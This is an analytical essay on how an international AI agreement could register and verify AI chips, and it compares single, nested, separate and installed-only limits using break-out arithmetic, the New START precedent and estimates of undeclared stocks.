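The companies involved with a chip also know different things about it. The manufacturer knows which chips it shipped and which broken ones came back. An owner that rents space in another company's hall may have no staff there, while the hall's operator knows when a rack got power but may not know who bought it. It would make sense for each company to report what it can see and for the registry to compare the reports. If Nvidia recorded sending a replacement and the operator never recorded receiving one, an investigator would know which chip to look for.

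If companies reported movements through their government, the other party would have one office to deal with and the government would be answerable for false reports, but it could also alter the reports before passing them on. Having companies report directly to an international registry would make alteration harder, though a government could still order a company on its territory to lie or stop reporting.

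A government may also stop reporting because another has stopped. In March 2023 the United States withheld its six-month data because Russia had withheld its own, and called this a lawful countermeasure. It published its totals in May but stopped the day-to-day notices in June. A chip agreement could require operators to keep their records up to date during a suspension, so that the parties could supply the missing data if they resumed reporting. The other parties would still have to decide whether to believe records that nobody had checked during the suspension.

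### Keeping the reports secret

New START let either country publish the overall totals, but both had to agree before either released identifiers, coordinates or site diagrams to the public. Each government still gave the other nearly all of its data. Companies would want more protection, since the foreign government might share what it learned with their competitors.

The first sample report shows when a hall received power and which chips its operator is installing. A few thousand reports like the second would show how often each of Nvidia's models fails. Investors would pay for this information, so the registry would need rules against trading on its data as well as protection against spies.

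Baker and colleagues prefer declarations that use technology to preserve confidentiality. A fairly simple version could work as follows:

1. Each day, the operator makes a file with the serial number, place and status of every chip at a site, and adds a long random number.
2. A standard mathematical function turns the file into a short code, called a hash. Changing a single entry in the file would produce a different code.
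3. The operator sends the other parties the hash and the site's totals, and keeps the file.
4. If inspectors choose that site, the operator gives them the file. They recompute the hash to confirm that nobody has changed the list, and then check the list against the chips.

The random number prevents anyone from discovering the list by testing likely guesses against the hash. The other parties would see serial numbers only for sites they visited, but the operator could not rewrite an old list after learning where the inspectors were going.

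With sealed lists, though, nobody could compare one site with another, so nobody would notice if two companies listed the same chip, or if a chip left one hall and never arrived at the next. An international registry could catch these errors if it saw all the serial numbers, and it could pass on only the discrepancies. But it would then hold a nearly complete record of where the world's computing power is located, and Baker and colleagues warn that verification can centralize information and power. A compromise would be to give the registry the serial numbers and movements, but replace each site's name and address with a code. The registry could ask for the real location when two records conflict.

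## Should installed, stored and spare chips have separate limits?

A registry that recorded every chip's status would let negotiators set separate limits on installed, stored and spare chips. They could also limit only the total, or only installed chips. The best choice depends largely on how quickly a country could install its stored and spare chips, and on how many chips the other parties might have missed.

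### Four ways to write the limits

One total would cover every chip a country has, whether it is in a rack, a warehouse or a repair shop, so nobody would have to agree on what "installed" means. For the company with 11,320 chips in the earlier example, the basic definitions gave installed counts from 7,520 to 11,320, but the total was the same under all of them. A total can also be based on factory records, so nobody has to find every data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that about 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts, so owners could spread a cluster among existing buildings.

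Nested ceilings would cap the total number of chips and set a smaller cap on installed chips, like New START's limit on deployed missiles and bombers. The smaller cap would limit how many chips can run in normal times, and the total cap would limit how many could run if the country broke the agreement. Owners could use the difference between the two caps as they like, for spares, deliveries or old machines awaiting sale.

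The main advantage of separate limits for installed, stored and spare chips is that a country couldn't close its data halls and keep all the chips in reserve. Each limit could also be based on need, estimated for example from the failure rate for spares or the construction schedule for stored chips, so an unexplained surplus would stand out.

An installed cap would limit only installed chips. Owners would have to declare stored chips but could keep any number, much as New START treated stored missiles. This is the easiest design for companies to accept, and they would have little reason to hide stored chips. It works best where powered slots are scarce, because stored chips then can't be put to much use for years.

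### How quickly could a reserve come into use?

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses "breakout time" for how long an actor would need to carry out a prohibited AI activity, and lists the time needed to build covert data centers as an open research question. To compare limits on chips, it helps to have a narrower measure. Break-out capacity, as used here, is the number of chips a country could add to its installed ones within a given time, using the chips and slots it already has:

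chips added after t days = the smallest of R, S and v × t

Here R is the number of chips in reserve, S is the number of free powered slots, and v is the number of chips crews can install each day.

Suppose a country has 1,000,000 installed chips, 130,000 stored chips, 20,000 spares and 40,000 free slots, and can install 5,000 chips a day. If it uses only its stored chips, it fills all 40,000 free slots in eight days and can't add more. With enough slots, it would have all 130,000 stored chips running after 26 days.

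The country could also install its spares if it had the slots, bringing the total added to 150,000 after 30 days. But it would then have nothing to replace failed chips with. At the 9% yearly removal rate used earlier, a million chips need about 250 replacements a day, so 20,000 spares would last about 80 days. The manufacturer might also stop sending replacements to a country that had just broken an agreement.

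The formula counts chips, so it can understate the gain in computing power. If the stored chips are 2.3 times as fast as the installed ones, the country can put 40,000 in its free slots and replace older chips with the other 90,000. The replacements add as much computing power as 117,000 older chips without using any free slots, if the halls can power and cool the new ones.

It also leaves out the million chips that are already running. At rated speed, a million H100s would finish a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 28 hours. Adding the 130,000 stored chips would shorten that to about 25 hours. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that the pace of AI research rises with the square root of the computing power used for it. Under that assumption, 13% more chips would speed up research by only about 6%.

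If an agreement mainly restricts what installed chips may do, a reserve of this size is a secondary danger, because a country that withdrew could use a million installed chips for forbidden work on the first day. The reserve matters more if the agreement is meant to keep two rivals' installed chips in balance, or if it is nearly as large as the installed stock.

### Is 5,000 a day realistic?

The best-documented fast installation is Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. NVIDIA (2024) announced that the building and its 100,000-chip cluster took 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. If all the chips were in place when training began, crews installed about 5,300 a day, but NVIDIA did not say how many were. The investment firm BOND quotes xAI as saying that it then doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in 92 days, a slower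 rate of about 1,090 a day.

The rate across the industry is higher. Bisnow's *Nvidia Earnings Show Strong But Shifting Data Center Demand* reports that in May 2025 Nvidia's chief financial officer said major cloud companies were deploying almost 72,000 Blackwell chips a week, or about 10,000 a day. This is probably their combined total. That August, Nvidia put its output at about 1,000 racks a week, which would also be about 72,000 chips.

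A rate of 5,000 chips a day is therefore high for one site but plausible for a large country working on five sites, each at the pace of the Colossus expansion. The industry's rate of 10,000 a day isn't necessarily an upper limit, because cloud companies could install chips only as fast as factories delivered them, while a country with a full warehouse wouldn't have to wait for deliveries.

The rate changes how long a break-out takes but not how large it can get:

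| Chips installed per day | Time to add 40,000 | Time to add 130,000, with enough slots |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 days | 130 days |
| 5,000 | 8 days | 26 days |
| 10,000 | 4 days | 13 days |

These times assume that chips start work on the day they are installed. If testing the network took ten days, every entry would be ten days longer.

Any rate in an agreement would soon need revision. Microsoft (2026) reported in July that it had cut its "dock-to-live" time, the time from a GPU's delivery to its first use, by nearly 50% in a year in its largest regions. In October, Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) reported a further cut of about 20% in one quarter for new GB300s. If both cuts applied to the same sites, the time fell by about 60% in 15 months.

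Adding new slots takes much longer than adding new racks. Large AI sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center* reports that the average American wait for grid power is four years. But once a building has a finished roof, Epoch AI normally allows only 150 days until first operation to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network.

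A government could also free up more slots for AI chips by removing ordinary servers from existing data halls. Older halls often can't support the newest racks, but some could hold air-cooled servers with eight chips each. The other parties should therefore treat 40,000 free slots as a minimum.

### One country under four designs

To compare the designs, suppose negotiators set every limit so that the country in the example just complies. A single limit on all chips would be 1,150,000. Nested ceilings would be 1,000,000 installed chips and 1,150,000 chips overall. Separate limits would be 1,000,000 installed chips, 130,000 stored chips and 20,000 spares. A cap on installed chips alone would be 1,000,000.

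| | One total | Nested ceilings | Separate limits | Installed cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the 40,000 free slots from storage | Allowed | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Move 30,000 old chips from racks to a warehouse | Allowed | Allowed | Violation | Allowed |
| Buy 100,000 more chips and store them | Violation | Violation | Violation | Allowed |
| Most chips it may lawfully run | 1,150,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
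| Most declared chips it could run after a break-out, with enough slots | 1,150,000 | 1,150,000 | 1,150,000 | No fixed limit |

One total and nested ceilings lead to the same number of chips in the end, but they differ in whether the country may run the last 150,000 without breaking the agreement. Under one total, it could lawfully fill its 40,000 free slots tomorrow. That would shrink its reserve and use up the slots, leaving less for a surprise increase.

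The lower ceiling gives the other parties some warning. Under nested ceilings, filling the free slots is a violation, and they might catch it partway through. They would have to be quick, because if countries had five days to report a change of status, as under New START, crews could install 25,000 chips before the first report was due.

Nested ceilings and separate limits differ most when a country reduces its installed chips. Suppose it shuts down 300,000 but keeps their slots powered. Under nested ceilings, it could store them all. With 450,000 chips in reserve and 340,000 free slots, it could then install 340,000 in 68 days. Separate limits would make it sell or scrap the 300,000, so it could install only 150,000. If the parties want reductions to last, that is a good reason to limit storage separately. Nested ceilings are enough if they only want to stop anyone from exceeding 1,150,000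 chips.

The installed cap looks just as safe in the first week, since the country still has only 40,000 free slots. But if the country spent years storing another 500,000 chips and building enough slots for its whole store, it could then install 630,000 chips in about four months.

Gan shows why that kind of growth could undermine an agreement. In the model, two countries pause AI development, one six months behind the other, while both keep adding computing power. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a cheater could advance. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years. Voluntary cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, because deterring a secret advance has become too expensive.

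Gan assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months. A cap on installed capacity would prevent that growth, but unlimited storage would bring back part of the danger, because a cheater with enough slots could install and run the stored chips too.

### A percentage for spares

A fixed allowance of 20,000 spares may suit a country with a million installed chips. But if the country closed half of its halls, it would need only about half as many spares, and the other 10,000 would become an ordinary reserve. An allowance of 2% of installed chips would shrink automatically from 20,000 to 10,000.

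No single percentage of spares would suit every owner. In the earlier calculation, a large cluster needed 0.8% if technicians replaced chips one at a time and 6.4% if they replaced boards of eight. The parties could set a percentage for each server model and a minimum number of spares for small owners, much as the European treaty did for retired weapons.

The percentage should apply to the average number of chips installed over the past year. Otherwise, an owner that lost a large hall to a fire or a power failure would be over its limit on spares. An owner might also overstate its installed chips to gain spares, but it would have little reason to, because 10,000 invented chips would allow only 200 more spares.

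A separate allowance for spares would be most useful with a single limit on all chips, because spares would otherwise take the place of running chips. Negotiators could set that limit at 1,130,000 and allow additional spares of up to 2% of installed chips. The allowance would be less useful with a lower limit on installed chips and a higher one on all chips, because spares could fit in the gap between the two.

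### The effect of a missing 5%

The example so far assumes that the country has declared all its chips. Suppose instead that it also has 57,500 undeclared chips, equal to 5% of its declared stock. Estimates of how many chips could go missing vary. Koopmanschap and Barten think that, with more work, much of the world's untraced stock could be linked to owners, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, or about 5% of the total. *Introducing Plan A*, an article on a proposed US-China pause, reports its planners' more optimistic estimate that governments could track down 98.5%. Even the remaining 1.5% would be about 17,000 chips in this example, almost as many as the whole spare pool.

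Hidden chips in boxes don't enlarge a quick break-out, because the country still has only 40,000 free slots. If it had enough slots, it could add 187,500 chips in about 38 days instead of 130,000 in 26 days. If the hidden chips are already running in a secret hall, the country has 1,057,500 installed chips before any break-out begins.

The same 57,500 chips put the country 5% over a single total limit of 1,150,000, but they would put it 44% over a separate storage limit of 130,000, and they are nearly three times the spare allowance. A limit on a small pool can therefore look precise even when the possible error is larger than the pool.

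The error grows in importance as the parties lower their ceiling. A government that is hiding chips will scrap the ones it declared and keep the hidden ones, so their number stays the same:

| Ceiling on all chips | Undeclared chips | Real total above the ceiling by |
|---|---|---|
| 1,150,000 | 57,500 | 5% |
| 575,000 | 57,500 | 10% |
| 230,000 | 57,500 | 25% |
| 115,000 | 57,500 | 50% |

Two rivals with 1,150,000 declared chips each could probably tolerate cheating on this scale. If each declared only 115,000, the same amount of cheating would give the cheater 50% more chips than its honest rival. Clerical errors are less worrying, because a 5% error in counting declared chips would shrink in proportion to the stock.

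Concealment also gets easier as the number of chips that matters gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide. If the 57,500 chips were H100s, their owner could split them among six sites and keep each below 10,000, where satellite detection becomes unreliable.

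If a treaty caps only installed chips, a country has less reason to hide the ones it stores, so its declarations are more likely to be complete. A tight limit on storage gives it a reason to lie about stored chips, which inspectors have the most trouble finding.

### How owners might respond

A storage limit would penalize owners whose buildings are late. Amazon's leaked emails implied deliveries of about 72,000 chips a month. If one company received chips at that rate and installed none of them, it would fill a national storage limit of 130,000 in less than two months. The delay may not be the owner's fault. Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some capacity it expected from other companies had arrived late.

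Negotiators could exempt chips assigned to a particular unfinished hall until the hall has power, but they would then have to judge whether each delay was genuine. Nested ceilings avoid this problem because a chip counts once toward the overall total whether it is waiting or installed.

A separate storage limit could also encourage companies to install chips before they need them. This could happen when a company is close to its storage limit and its country is still below its limit on installed chips. More chips would then be ready for a large training run, which is presumably the opposite of what the negotiators wanted. Still, some early installation might be acceptable, because a chip in a declared hall is easier to check than one in a warehouse.

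Building halls early would be worse, because it would remove the shortage of slots that slows a break-out. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a gigawatt of server power typically costs $30 billion in computing hardware and $14 billion in everything else. If each chip needs 1.67 kilowatts, slots for the 90,000 stored chips that have none would cost about $2.1 billion, less than half the price of the chips. A country that already had the chips could spend that much to raise its break-out capacity from 40,000 chips to 130,000. None of the four designs limits slots, so the parties should at least require each other to declare free slots.

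One reply to concerns about storage is that newer chips make stockpiled ones outdated. Belfield argues that this happens within years or even months, which makes the most advanced chips hard to stockpile. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a chip stored for two years would do about 39% as much work per watt as a new one, so an owner short of power would rather install new chips.

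Stored chips lose value as newer ones go on sale, so companies will probably keep their stores small even without a legal limit. This reasoning is weaker for governments, which may accept the loss. It also wouldn't hold if an agreement stopped chip production or slowed it sharply, because stored chips would keep most of their value if their owners had nothing better to install.

### Is a small limit worth checking?

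Every extra limit needs its own definition, reports and inspections. A limit on spare chips, for instance, requires checking failure rates and repair times to control only 20,000 chips, or 1.7% of the country's stock. Spending the same money on checking the total more carefully might find more missing chips.

New START's negotiators faced a similar choice. The treaty's preamble called for simpler and less costly verification than START I's, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. The negotiators also dropped START I's separate limit on spare mobile missiles, though not necessarily to cut costs.

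In Gan's model, an agreement lasts only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country no more than that country gains from cooperating. In the model's example, halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation from 18.9 months to 31.8, and doubling it makes cooperation unworkable from the start. The numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning applies to sub-limits. A limit on spares could shorten the agreement if it adds much to the cost of monitoring and little to deterrence.

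A separate limit should at least be larger than the likely error in the count. Since 57,500 chips could be missing, a limit of 130,000 on stored chips is of doubtful use, and a limit of 20,000 on spares would not protect against hidden stocks. The limit on spares could still stop an owner from openly calling a large reserve "spares".

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organization, would reject all four designs. It says that treating AI as a weapon suited to "count-and-cap" verification is a category error, because AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over the inputs to it. This objection counts against very fine distinctions between chips, but it doesn't show that limiting them would be pointless, since the institute lists computing power among those inputs. Better algorithms let the same chips do more, so the limit would have to fall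 over time to have the same effect, and each reduction would make any hidden chips more important.

### When one total is better

A single limit on all chips is better when the reserve is small relative to the number installed, and when the parties trust factory records more than inspections inside data halls. It is also better when there are many free slots and crews can install chips quickly, because a chip's current status is then a poor guide to whether it will be in use next week.

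The country in the example fits the first condition. With one total instead of nested ceilings, it could run at most 15% more chips, and it would have to build 110,000 slots to reach that maximum. In return, the parties would avoid most disputes about what counts as installed, and owners could replace, repair and store chips without breaking a limit. The registry should still record status and free slots, because a rush to install chips would be a useful warning even if it were lawful.

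The lower ceiling on running chips becomes worth having when the reserve is much larger. If the country had a million chips in storage instead of 130,000, a single limit high enough to include them would let it double its running chips without breaking any rule. Under nested ceilings, that expansion would be a violation from the first day.
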